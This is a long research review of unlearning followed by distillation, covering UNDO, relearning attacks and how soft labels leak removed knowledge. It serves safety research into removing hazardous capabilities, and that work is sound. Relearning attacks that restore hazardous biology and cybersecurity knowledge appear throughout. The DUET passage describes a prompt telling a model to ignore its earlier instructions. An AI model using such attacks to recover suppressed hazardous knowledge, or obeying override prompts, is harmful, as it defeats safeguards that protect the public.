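As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of Unlearn-and-Distill with randomly initialised students or a test on a larger model, although the original is not hard to repeat. The code is public, and pretraining took two to three days on four Nvidia H200 processors for language and on a single older A100 for arithmetic.

Ordinary unlearned teachers seem to be just as fragile when they are bigger. Sondej and colleagues trained models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, roughly 30 times the size of the arithmetic models, to stop giving harmful answers about animal abuse. The standard unlearning methods seemed to work well, but a relearning attack reversed their effects almost completely after a single pass through its data. It is still unknown whether randomly initialised students of those teachers would resist the same attack.

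*DUET* (2026) also combines unlearning and distillation but addresses a different question. Its teacher is a model instructed before each question to avoid a subject, and its student is trained to behave the same way without the instructions. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the instructions cut the original model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. The student resisted this prompt better because it had no instructions to ignore. The attack changes only the prompt, so it cannot show whether the student's weights still hold the knowledge.

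*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes a relearning attack that targets what a model knows about images. After fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten visual data, the model's accuracy on questions about that data rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. This result is encouraging for distillation as an unlearning tool, but it does not replicate the comparison between a randomly initialised student, its teacher and an oracle.

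The most substantial criticism came from Fabien Roger, who had earlier co-written a study of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. In the discussion of Lee and colleagues' post, he questioned whether unlearning followed by distillation really differs from filtering the data. As he understands RMU, it makes a model produce noise when the text looks harmful and behave normally otherwise, so distilling that model would amount to using it as a harmful-text detector. A developer could instead train a small classifier on the same few labelled examples and use it to decide which passages the new model should skip.

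Foote replied that the small changes unlearning makes to a model's outputs on harmless text are probably important, as the data-centre example suggests. Roger was only about 60% sure of his view, and the team had not run an experiment that could settle it. Lee argued on practical grounds that a developer often discovers a harmful capability by seeing a model use it, and may not know which documents produced it. Unlearning lets the developer suppress the behaviour, check the result and try again before paying for distillation, whereas the effects of a data filter become clear only after the new model is trained.

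Lee's argument is a good reason to prefer unlearning when the source of a capability is obscure, but it does not address Roger's point about passages that the unlearned model fails to recognise as harmful. If RMU works like a switch, those passages reach the student with essentially the original model's labels, and a fresh student will learn from them as it would from any other text. A useful experiment would train one fresh model by Unlearn-and-Distill and another on data filtered by a classifier that needs little compute, using the same labelled examples for both. Lee and colleagues' oracle cannot replace the second model because its data was filtered perfectly.

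## Students that start from trained weights

Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute because it has to learn everything again. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues tried a student that keeps part of its teacher's weights. They damaged a copy of the unlearned model, then distilled the undamaged original into it until the copy recovered the wanted abilities. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Its students fall between the warm-started students of the oracle-matching experiment, which kept all their old weights, and the fresh students, which kept none.

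### One weight under UNDO

UNDO sets each of the student's starting weights with the formula

student's weight = (1 − α) · teacher's weight + α · β · N

N is a random number of the kind used to initialize a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old weight to give up, and β controls how strong the noise is. With α at 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and with both α and β at 1, it starts fresh. In most of the experiments, β is 0.1.

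Take an invented weight of 0.04 in one of the Korean model's 320-by-1,280 matrices. For a matrix of that size, the initialisation method that Lee and colleagues use draws numbers between about −0.061 and 0.061. Suppose it draws −0.05. At α = 0.6, the student's weight is

0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.016 − 0.003 = 0.013

| α | β | Kept from teacher | Noise | Student's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
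| 0 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.032 | −0.001 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.016 | −0.003 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

At β = 0.1, shrinking the weights causes most of the damage, and the noise adds little. Lee and colleagues varied α and β and found that α strongly affected robustness, while β mattered mainly when α was very small.

Shrinking alone destroys no information, since anyone who knew α could scale the weights back up. It probably works indirectly, by forcing distillation to change the weights. An undamaged copy already matches its teacher, so distillation has nothing to correct. When damage makes the student's outputs wrong on everything, distillation has to correct them, and it rewards only the behaviour that the unlearned teacher shows. Scaling the weights back up would also repair the student, but it would restore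 the suppressed knowledge too. Since UNDO students relearn more slowly than their teachers, training seems to repair them mostly in some other way, at least when the damage is heavy.

### What robustness costs

Lee and colleagues started from their MaxEnt teachers and tried eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8. They trained each student until it recovered 95% of the teacher's wanted ability or had gone through the pretraining data once. They ran each setting with five random seeds and scored robustness on the scale described earlier, from 0 (no better than the teacher) to 1 (as good as the oracle).

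Robustness and training time both rose with α. In the language task, the two rose roughly in proportion to each other, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning. In arithmetic, students improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. Developers therefore cannot assume that a value of α that is safe for one subject will be safe for another.

A student with half of the oracle's robustness took about 30% as much training as the oracle. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle with 60% to 80% of the training. These percentages are based on training steps, so they slightly understate UNDO's computation. Each distillation step also runs the teacher on each passage, which adds about a third more computation when the two models are the same size, so 30% of the steps is closer to 40% of the computation.

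Fabien Roger was disappointed that half the robustness took 30% of the pretraining compute, which he called "brutally expensive". He wrote that one might have hoped for nearly complete robustness with 1%. Lee replied that the attack was extremely strong and that developers previously had no way to gain robustness by using more compute. Foote thought the percentages were useful for comparing noise levels but should not be read as fixed compute requirements, because AI companies may have faster ways to distil. She added that the method requires less extra compute if a company already plans to distil.

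Roger doubted that anyone would want the middle of the range, because a run at half the cost of retraining would save little over a full distillation, give less robustness and add risk to an expensive operation. But he accepted that a run at about 10% of the cost of retraining could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

Foote's last point is a good argument for unlearning the teacher, but a weaker one for UNDO. A company that already distils into random weights pays only for the unlearning step and has no reason to keep the teacher's damaged weights. UNDO saves money for a company that would not otherwise distil, or that wants to reuse old weights.

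UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including those used for other things. Roger and Foote both expected better results from aiming the noise at the weights most responsible for the unwanted knowledge. Chen and colleagues later found that which weights change matters more than how far they move, which supports this expectation.

Even so, uniform damage worked better in these small models than the robust unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), trains a model so that small changes to its weights barely affect its outputs. Another, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representations of forget examples. Both lost much of their effect under the longer attack. UNDO at α = 0.6 held up better after both 40 and 500 attack steps. It was also more robust than UNDIAL, which distils without damaging the weights first.

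### Hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues then tried UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The benchmark's forget and retain texts differ in so many ways besides subject that an unlearning method can learn to tell them apart by style, and then not work on the actual questions. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemini Flash, rewrite both sets as questions and answers, and used these to make MaxEnt and RMU teachers for each subject.

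They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so each student started with its teacher's weights multiplied by 0.75, without added noise. They then distilled each teacher into its student on about 300 million tokens of the general mixture described earlier.

The relearning attacks varied the data, its format, passage length and the learning rate. Some also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning, which was especially effective against RepNoise. Averaged over four seeds, the UNDO students relearned more slowly than their teachers for both subjects and both unlearning methods.

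They also lost general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU was 4.88% lower on average, and heavier damage made it far worse:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so an accuracy of 0.25 is no better than guessing. At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well for Korean and arithmetic, Gemma-2-2B did not recover. At α = 0.25 it did, but UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the small experiments, because rival methods offered about the same balance between robustness and general knowledge.

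Lee and colleagues attribute the incomplete recovery to too little training. They lacked the resources to train longer and did not have Google's pretraining data, which may cover the lost abilities better than their own mixture. Results from their small models support the idea that more training was needed. At α = 0.6, the students needed about 20% of the pretraining corpus to recover in arithmetic and about 35% in the language task, or roughly 700 million tokens for the language model. Gemma-2-2B has about 26 times as many parameters as that model but had fewer than half as many tokens for recovery.

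A larger developer could check this explanation. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its 2-trillion-token corpus, it would have to train on 400 to 700 billion tokens. Each of Lee and colleagues' runs took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200 processor. At that speed, 100 processors would finish in four to seven days.

The loss of general knowledge also makes the relearning result harder to interpret. A weaker model may learn hazardous biology more slowly just because it is worse at learning biology. Nobody has trained an oracle for Gemma-2-2B to compare against, so the test shows that UNDO slows relearning, but not how much of the hazardous knowledge is gone.

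### Google's models distilled in pretraining

Companies that distil commercial models choose the student's starting weights mainly based on cost and quality. Some begin with random weights, some cut down a larger model, and some fine-tune a model they already have. The 2025 experiments provide much stronger support for claiming that knowledge has been removed when the student starts from random weights than when it starts from either kind of trained weights.

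Google's smaller Gemma models are the main example of distillation in pretraining. To improve quality, the Gemma Team trained its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models to match a larger model's probabilities instead of using ordinary next-word prediction (*Gemma 2*, 2024). In a trial with 500 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks when distilled from a larger teacher and 60.3 when trained from scratch. The team distilled every size of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

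Neither report gives the students' starting weights. They were probably random, since pretraining normally starts from random weights and these runs covered trillions of tokens. It is unclear whether the current generation was distilled at all. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's but does not mention distillation, and it describes only the 12-billion-parameter model as trained from scratch. Google would need to provide more detail to support a claim of knowledge removal that depends on students starting from random weights.

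If the starting weights were random, this recipe is close to Unlearn-and-Distill. Adding unlearning to such a recipe could also take little extra compute. Google distilled Gemma-2-2B, which Lee and colleagues struggled to repair, on 2 trillion tokens. If Google had unlearned the teacher before that run, it would have had a student of the unlearned model without any extra distillation.

Google's practice still differs from the experiments in two ways that could matter. Google's teachers are larger than their students, which Lee and colleagues did not test. For Gemma 3, Google also kept only 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of about 262,000, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities. A MaxEnt teacher that spreads its probability evenly would therefore give the student a different random set of tokens each time. Over many passages these sets average out to the same even spread,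 but Lee and colleagues trained only on the full probabilities.

Distillation also continues after pretraining. The Gemma Team distils Gemma 3 again from a large instruction-tuned teacher, when the student already has trained weights. If Google unlearned only the pretraining teacher, this later teacher could reintroduce the removed subject. The compressed versions go through another round, typically of 5,000 steps, with the uncompressed model as the teacher. That should be harmless if the uncompressed model never learned the subject. If it only suppresses the subject, rounding the weights during compression could undo the unlearning.

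### Students cut down from a larger model

Pruning makes a small model by deleting the least useful parts of a large one, and the developer then distils the original into the pruned model to recover lost performance. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used this method at Nvidia to make the Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has about 15 billion parameters. They passed 1,024 text samples through the large model and scored its parts by how strongly each activated. Then they removed the lowest-scoring neurons, attention heads and embedding channels, or whole layers.

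They also compared pruned and random starting weights for a student with about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the KL divergence from the teacher before and after distillation on about 1.8 billion tokens:

| Starting weights | KL before | KL after |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, narrower layers | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| Pruned, fewer layers | 8.35 | 0.49 |
| Random | 12.27 | 2.34 |

Pruning is useful because it gives the student this head start. Minitron 8B was trained on 94 billion tokens, about 1.2% of the 8 trillion used to train its parent, and scored 63.8 on MMLU compared with the parent's 66.6. But if the parent were an unlearned model that only suppressed the unwanted subject, the pruned student could inherit much of the structure that makes the subject easy to relearn.

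This is an inference from how pruning works, since Lee and colleagues did not test a pruned student. UNDO is only a rough guide because it shrinks all weights equally, while pruning keeps the parts that matter most. Still, the small UNDO students needed 20% to 35% of the corpus to recover from damage at α = 0.6, so a student that recovers with about 1% has probably kept far more of its old structure.

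Pruning may also remove some hidden knowledge by accident. Neurons that serve only the suppressed subject would respond weakly to ordinary text, so they would score low and be removed first. Pruned models do lose abilities that their developers want to keep. Nvidia researchers applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024). *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that one of the resulting models, with half the layers removed, solved 23.9% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test after distillation on about 94 billion tokens. That is about 49% of the original model's score.

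However, a low score could mean that pruning either removed the ability or just disrupted it. Only a relearning attack with mathematics problems could show which.

Developers still use this recipe. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a repeated version, in which Mistral pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and distilled, then pruned and distilled that student to reach 8 billion, and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher throughout. Mistral's developers compare the process to continued pretraining of the parent. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to a Polish-language model. Meta's 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models are usually included in this group as pruned descendants of Llama 3.1 8B.

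Mistral's results show that facts are lost as the student shrinks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the parent answered 79.3% of the questions, the 14-billion-parameter student 74.9%, and the smallest student 59.2%, although the parent taught them throughout. Some suppressed facts would probably disappear in the same way, especially from the smallest model, but a developer would have to test the student to find out which ones.

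Mistral's pruning method might undo one kind of unlearning. It narrows the layers by keeping the directions along which the model's activations vary most and dropping the rest. The 8-billion-parameter student has 4,096 such dimensions, down from 5,120 in the student it was pruned from. Minor Component Unlearning, described earlier, resists relearning because it changes the model along directions with little variation. Pruning might remove those changes and keep the directions in which the old knowledge is easiest to recover. Distillation from the unlearned teacher would then restore the right outputs, but perhaps only by suppressing the old knowledge rather than removing it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, so a developer who uses both methods can't assume that the unlearning survives.

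The loss function matters too. In its general form, Muralidharan and colleagues' loss adds two terms to output matching. The first is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, which would reward the student for learning any removed fact that appeared in the transfer data, whatever the unlearned teacher predicted. The second makes the student's internal activations match the teacher's, which may still represent the removed subject even when the teacher's outputs don't reveal it. Lee and colleagues' students learned from outputs alone, so those results do not extend to students trained with either term. Mistral chose KL divergence alone because it performed better than a mixture with next-word prediction, and this loss is also less likely to restore removed knowledge.

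A pruned student has one further disadvantage, because traits can pass through unrelated data more easily when the student descends from its teacher.

### Existing models fine-tuned on a teacher's outputs

The most familiar distilled models may be the small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They are generally described as existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by R1. In such cases, the student's starting weights come from a model other than the teacher, often one made by a different company.

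Unlearning the teacher does not change the student's starting weights. Suppose a developer removed hazardous biology from R1 and then fine-tuned a Llama model on R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The Llama model would still have whatever knowledge of hazardous biology it started with. It might not even suppress that knowledge, because nothing in the transfer data would train it to stop answering questions on the subject.

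The oracle-matching experiment is the closest test. Its warm-started student relearned the removed knowledge quickly, even though the conditions were much more favorable to removal. A student trained only on a teacher's mathematics outputs should be at least as easy to attack, if it loses the knowledge at all.

Ministral 3 also belongs in this group, since Mistral changes teachers after pretraining. It fine-tunes the instruction-following versions to match the probabilities of a stronger model, Mistral Medium 3. For the smallest reasoning version, it uses Magistral Small 1.2 as the teacher, because ordinary fine-tuning had made the model wordy and repetitive. An instruction-following Ministral could therefore get a given fact from Small 3.1 or learn it later from Medium 3, so it could still have the fact if Mistral removed it from only one of them.

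Developers can also train an existing model on a teacher's probabilities for much longer. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), for example, studies distillation during continued pretraining. Longer training gives old knowledge more chance to fade, but in the oracle-matching experiment, even a full pass through the pretraining data was not enough.

In *DUET*, the developer does want the student to forget. The student starts as a copy of the original model. It trains on as few as 100 questions about the unwanted subject and learns to match the teacher only on the tokens the teacher scores highest. This takes far less data than other unlearning methods, but such light training probably leaves the old knowledge in the weights.

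A developer who wants to fine-tune an existing model could first apply unlearning to both that model and the teacher. Any robustness would then have to come from the unlearning method itself. RepSelect or Minor Component Unlearning would be a better choice than RMU, but their developers tested them against direct relearning attacks, and it is not known whether their effects would last through a long distillation run.

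## What the teacher's outputs reveal about the removed subject

A randomly initialized student starts with no knowledge of the removed subject, but it can still learn whatever the teacher's outputs reveal. Those outputs can reveal a fact that the teacher never gives as an answer, because soft labels also include the probabilities of lower-ranked answers.

### A badly unlearned teacher

RMU in arithmetic produced the weakest of Lee and colleagues' six results. The RMU teacher retained less of the wanted arithmetic than the MaxEnt teacher and more of the unwanted arithmetic. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation helps less when unlearning balances retention and removal this poorly. In their post about the paper, they add that a weakly suppressed capability can leak through the teacher's outputs, allowing the student to rebuild it.

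This is plausible, but only one clear case supports it. The RMU language teacher also had a poor balance, yet Lee and colleagues describe only the arithmetic student as disappointing.

Accuracy is also only a rough measure of how much removed knowledge a teacher's outputs still reveal. Suppose a teacher answers "7 × 8 =" with 54 at a probability of 30% and 56 at 20%. It gets the question wrong, just as a MaxEnt teacher usually would, but a student that matches it learns that 56 is one of the two most likely answers. If each answer is a single token, that student's loss on the correct one is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6, compared with about 12.5 for a student of an ideal MaxEnt teacher. A relearning attack therefore has much less to restore in the first student. RMU could easily leave this kind of information in the outputs, because it scrambles activations without setting any target for the outputs.

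### What labels on neighbouring text give away

Deleting the removed subject from the transfer data may not avoid the problem. In Addie Foote's data-centre example, described earlier, the remaining sentence about the public site can still give away the secret one. The table gives invented numbers for the place name that comes next in that sentence. The teacher is the original model, and the student has so far learned only from the filtered text.

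| Next word | Teacher P | Student Q | P · ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public site | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.301 |
| Secret site | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.476 |
| Anywhere else | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.186 |

The whole penalty comes from the secret site, so training raises the student's probability for that site even though it never appears in the student's data. In ordinary pretraining, the target would be the public site with probability 1, and the student would learn nothing about the secret site from this sentence.

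Unlearning the teacher helps only if it changes the label on this sentence. Even reducing the secret site's probability from 0.40 to 0.02 may not be enough, since the site would still stand out if no other town had a probability above 0.001. Foote also pointed out that a classifier for finding such leaks would have to check more than the teacher's top prediction, which here is the harmless public site.

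In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in image classifiers. They split photographs from 20 broad categories into five domains, each with different members of every category. For example, the aquatic mammals might be dolphins in one domain and seals in another. One teacher learned two domains. Its student trained on the teacher's labels for only one of them, sometimes with added images from domains the teacher had never seen.

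| Student's transfer data | Accuracy on the teacher's other domain | Accuracy on a domain new to both models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared domain only | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Shared domain and one extra | 77.2% | 49.0% |
| Shared domain and two extra | 85.2% | 51.9% |

The student never saw an image from the teacher's other domain, but its accuracy there rose by 47 percentage points. More images also meant more training, which could explain part of the gain, but accuracy on the domain neither model knew rose by less than 7 points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the teacher's knowledge.

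The extra images had to be fairly similar to those the teacher knew. In a longer experiment, a student learned from three teachers in turn and averaged 61.9% across their four domains without extra images. The average rose to 71.4% with an extra domain from the same categories and to 67.0% with photographs of birds. With handwritten digits it was 59.8%, although those runs varied widely. (Subliminal learning, which can work through unrelated data, is a separate effect.)

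Michel and colleagues warn that distillation could pass on undesired knowledge in this way. Their teachers had not unlearned anything, so the warning applies most directly to a developer who filters the transfer data and distils from the original model. If the removed subject is hazardous biology, ordinary biology articles could have the same role as the extra images.

### Whether unlearning the teacher amounts to filtering

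Fabien Roger's objection, that distilling an RMU model is much like using it to filter the data, depends on what the unlearned teacher does with text that looks harmless. Foote answered by separating filtering before pretraining from filtering before distillation:

| Procedure | What the student learns to predict | How the removed subject could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the text, then pretrain | The remaining text | Passages the filter missed |
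| Filter the text, then distil the original model | The original model's probabilities | Missed passages, and labels on the remaining text |
| Unlearn the model, then distil it | The unlearned model's probabilities | Anything the unlearned model still predicts |

In her view, unlearning before distillation is comparable to filtering before pretraining. Filtering before distillation is worse than either, because the teacher still knows the subject.

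Roger saw the point but doubted it held for RMU in practice. He expects RMU to add a large vector to the model's internal activations when the text looks harmful and leave them almost unchanged otherwise. If so, even an unlearned teacher's label on the data-centre sentence would still reveal the secret site.

The team's TinyStories results give Roger's view some support. Neither filtering the transfer data nor unlearning the teacher worked, although the team believe that filtering before pretraining would have. Both failures would make sense if the teacher's labels on ordinary story text still carried information about trees, the removed subject. The evidence is thin because the team published neither figures nor the name of the unlearning method.

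The arithmetic result fits Roger's picture less well, and he said he would have guessed the opposite. If RMU worked like a reliable switch, its student would get only noise on multiplication problems and should relearn slowly. The teacher's scores suggest that the switch is unreliable, missing some multiplication and division problems and disrupting many addition and subtraction problems.

The small classifier that Roger proposes instead has the same weakness on sentences that look harmless. The student would skip the tokens that the classifier flags, or learn noise on them, and would learn the original model's probabilities on the rest. The classifier would probably not flag the sentence about the public data centre.

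To test Roger's conjecture without training a student, a developer could compare the original and unlearned models' probabilities on text close to the removed subject. If the KL divergence between them is almost zero on sentences where the original model reveals a removed fact, the unlearned teacher will reveal it too.

### Recovering facts that the student never saw

The data-centre sentence concerns the same company as the secret, but Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft labels can reveal facts that have no logical connection to the student's data. They had teachers memorise random pairings of inputs and classes, trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the inputs, and tested the students on the rest. Because the pairings were random, a student without information from the teacher could only guess.

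The simplest case is a linear classifier with 1,600 weights and two classes. It scores each input x as w·x, and the sign of the score gives the class. If the student is given the score rather than just the class, each input provides one equation in the teacher's unknown weights. With 1,600 independent equations, all the weights can be solved for.

Suppose the teacher has memorised 2,000 pairings, well within its capacity of about 3,200, and the student sees 80% of them. That gives the student 1,600 equations, enough to reconstruct the teacher and work out the other 400 answers. In the experiment, students passed 99% accuracy on the held-out pairings at almost exactly this point.

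Larger networks leaked less completely. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. Each sequence was randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes, so guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Share of pairings in the student's data | Accuracy on the other pairings |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

They also stopped training some small transformers after these had memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic (where only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts) but before they had learned the general rule. With enough soft labels, students of these teachers got every held-out memorised sum right. The students still did badly on sums outside the teacher's training data, so they had copied what the teacher remembered without working out the rule.

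The effect depends heavily on the softmax temperature, the number τ by which a developer divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. If three answers have scores of 10, 5 and 0, their probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at τ = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at τ = 10. The higher temperature keeps the order but makes the differences among unlikely answers large enough for the student to learn from. The GPT-2 experiment used τ = 20. In the modular arithmetic experiment, students at τ = 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher they had. Lee and colleagues distilled at τ = 1, so their results may understate what a student would learn at a higher temperature.

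Shared starting weights could have helped knowledge leak in the GPT-2 experiment, where teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2. For the smaller networks, Behrens and Zdeborová's main text does not specify whether any student started from the same weights as its teacher. The linear case did not depend on shared starting weights, because the researchers calculated the student's weights directly from the teacher's scores. Soft labels can therefore leak knowledge to a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting weights, though the leakage may be weaker in a large network.

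One of their other tests comes close to comparing filtering with unlearning. They deleted every example of one class from the student's data, and the student could still recognise some members of that class. When they instead set the class's probability to zero in the labels of all the other examples, accuracy on it fell sharply. This edit largely stopped the student from learning about the class through other examples' labels, which deleting the class's own examples had not done. The same edit would be difficult to make for a language model, because few subjects have words of their own whose probabilities a developer could set to zero.

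Setting the smallest probabilities in each label to zero also reduced the leak. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore suspect that memorised facts may not transfer to the student when developers keep only the teacher's top predictions, a common way to save storage. Gemma 3's sampled labels would still occasionally include an unlikely token.

These experiments favoured leakage because the teachers had not unlearned anything and the students saw labels for up to 80% of a small set of very similar items. An unlearned teacher should reveal less, as long as unlearning changed its labels on the inputs the student sees.

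### Students of unlearned image classifiers

Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) did use unlearned teachers in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*. They trained image classifiers on four datasets, chose five categories in each and used up to eight methods to unlearn half the training images in those categories. They then trained students on the unlearned models' labels for a mixture of forgotten images and ordinary test images. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten images in a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds.

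| Unlearning method | Unlearned model | Student, plain distillation | Student, recovery attack | Attack that also retrains the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 33.2% | 36.4% | 88.4% | 96.0% |
| Boundary unlearning | 8.4% | 12.8% | 85.6% | 96.0% |
| SalUn | 12.8% | 10.8% | 71.2% | 94.8% |
| UNSC | 30.4% | 32.0% | 66.0% | 97.6% |

Under plain distillation, the students did about as badly as their teachers on the forgotten data. The large gains required an attack designed to correct the teacher's errors, and even that did not always work. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, the attack raised accuracy on images forgotten with influence functions only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

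It is also unclear whether the students recovered anything the developer had removed. Half the beagle photographs stayed in the training data, so a model retrained without the other half would still recognise most beagles, including many in the forgotten photographs. Sui and colleagues do not compare their students with such a model.

The original classifier's accuracy on unseen test images, 89.5% for the pets, is a rough substitute because it measures how well a model can do without memorising the particular photographs. Across 31 combinations of dataset and unlearning method, no student that learned from labels alone beat the original's test accuracy. These students may simply have recognised breeds that the unlearned model still partly knew.

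Attacks that also retrained the unlearned model did better, beating the original's test accuracy in 21 of the 31 combinations. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one recovered model classified 98.5% of the forgotten images correctly but only 59.8% of the test images, although the attack had used both sets. General knowledge of the categories can hardly explain this gap. The unlearned weights probably still held information about the particular images, but the label-only results do not show that the outputs revealed it.

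### Sampled answers and memorised text

With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher generates, which may include answers the teacher gives only rarely. If 1% of the teacher's responses to a question reveal a removed fact, the probability that at least one of 128 responses reveals it is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this in unlearned language models. Its score is the average result for the most revealing of k responses, where a response counts as 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to disfavour the answers in the forget set, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model and adds any leaks to the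 forget set.

| Model | 1 response | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model scores 0.622 after 128 tries without having seen the facts, so much of the apparent leakage is lucky guessing. In another test, which asked what number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, a model retrained without the news story produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries. The better measure of residual knowledge is therefore the difference between a model's score and the retrained model's. After 128 tries, this difference is 0.213 for GradDiff and 0.123 for NPO. RULE's very low score means the model avoids correct answers that an uninformed model would sometimes guess.

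Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage depended more on top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens, than on temperature. On the TOFU benchmark with top-p at 0.2, drawing more samples revealed little additional information, even at a high temperature. A developer could therefore generate hard labels with a low top-p and then search the text for the removed subject. A text search can't screen soft labels this way, because they include even a token with a 1% probability every time the student trains on the passage.

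They also noticed that once a model has produced the first token of a sensitive answer, it often completes the rest with high confidence. When the transfer data include the removed subject, the passage itself supplies that first token, so the teacher's soft label for the next one may reveal much more than its answer to a test question.

Tests can also miss knowledge that appears only in another wording or script. In an example from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), unlearning with Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet cut a model's probability for the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. Such a teacher could pass a test in the Latin alphabet and still reveal the fact through transfer data in Hindi's own script.

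Students seem to inherit long passages less easily than short facts. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. As a baseline, they trained another small model directly on the text. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. A student trained on soft labels inherited 18 of these, and one trained on hard labels inherited 50.

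The difference supports a concern in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that a teacher that can recite its training data will expose students to it, especially through hard labels. However, the hard-label student inherited less than 3% of the passages that only the teacher had memorised.

Borkar and colleagues also tested filtering by removing the 706 passages that the soft-label student had memorised and distilling again from the same teacher, which had memorised nearly all of them. The new student memorised only four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep copyrighted text out of a student, but it is weaker evidence about facts, because a student can learn where a data centre is without reproducing 50 tokens of text. The experiment also does not directly test a randomly initialised student of an unlearned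 model, because the teacher had not unlearned the passages and the students started from pretrained weights.

Raising the temperature reduced memorisation in this experiment but increased leakage in Behrens and Zdeborová's. The two results are compatible. Borkar and colleagues' students had the passages in their transfer data, and flatter labels trained them less strongly to reproduce each exact word. Behrens and Zdeborová tested facts missing from the transfer data, and in that case flatter labels carry more information about the teacher's other answers. A developer who raises the temperature to prevent copying could therefore make it easier for the student to learn removed facts.

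## How traits pass through unrelated data

The leaks described so far came through transfer data that resembled the removed material, such as a sentence about the same company or another sequence from the same memorised set. Subliminal learning does not require this resemblance. In principle, a developer could remove all biology from the transfer data and still pass on some hazardous biology knowledge through arithmetic exercises. The risk depends largely on the student's starting weights.

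### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They threw away any output that broke a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the rest. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it chose owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

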